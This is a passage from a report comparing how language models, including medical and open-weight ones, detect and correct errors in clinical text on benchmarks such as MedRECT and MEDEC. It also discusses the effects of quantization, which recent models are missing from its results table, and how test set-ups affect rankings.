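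This helps explain why the medical models did poorly on MedRECT. Medical training probably helped them, but they started from weaker models than Qwen3-32B. Training on error correction seems the better choice for this task, judging by the gains that both Iwase and colleagues and Iwamoto and colleagues got from it.

People who run a model themselves often compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Using 8 bits per parameter made almost no difference to Qwen3 30B-A3B. With 4 bits, the win rate of its non-thinking version fell from 0.532 to 0.525, so a hospital with limited hardware would lose little by compressing the model. But because of compression, two studies that name the same open-weight model may have run slightly different versions of it.

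### Results for the newest models

The newest models in the 14-test table are of the GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 generation, and several rows use models from 2024. No row includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Current open-weight and closed models would therefore probably score higher, and their order may have changed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MEDEC*, which has detection results for 13 models, lists MEDEC as not yet saturated, so that test at least still has room to show differences between newer models.

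Large open-weight models have come close to closed ones on errors that the text itself reveals. Among current models, the gap may well be larger for obscure facts that a model has to have stored.

More recent results are available for finding language errors, which is a different task. *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* (2026), from Revise, a company that sells proofreading software, covers 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and was last updated in November 2026. Its planted errors are mistakes such as typos, confused words and faulty grammar, and its list of error types has no category for false facts.

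The test shows how much the set-up can affect a ranking. Each model sees up to 2,000 words at a time and has three turns to edit them. According to Revise, longer passages and fewer turns favor models that reason less, because models that reason a lot tend to get lost. The same could happen when models check long documents for factual errors, and most tests in the table used one set-up for every model.
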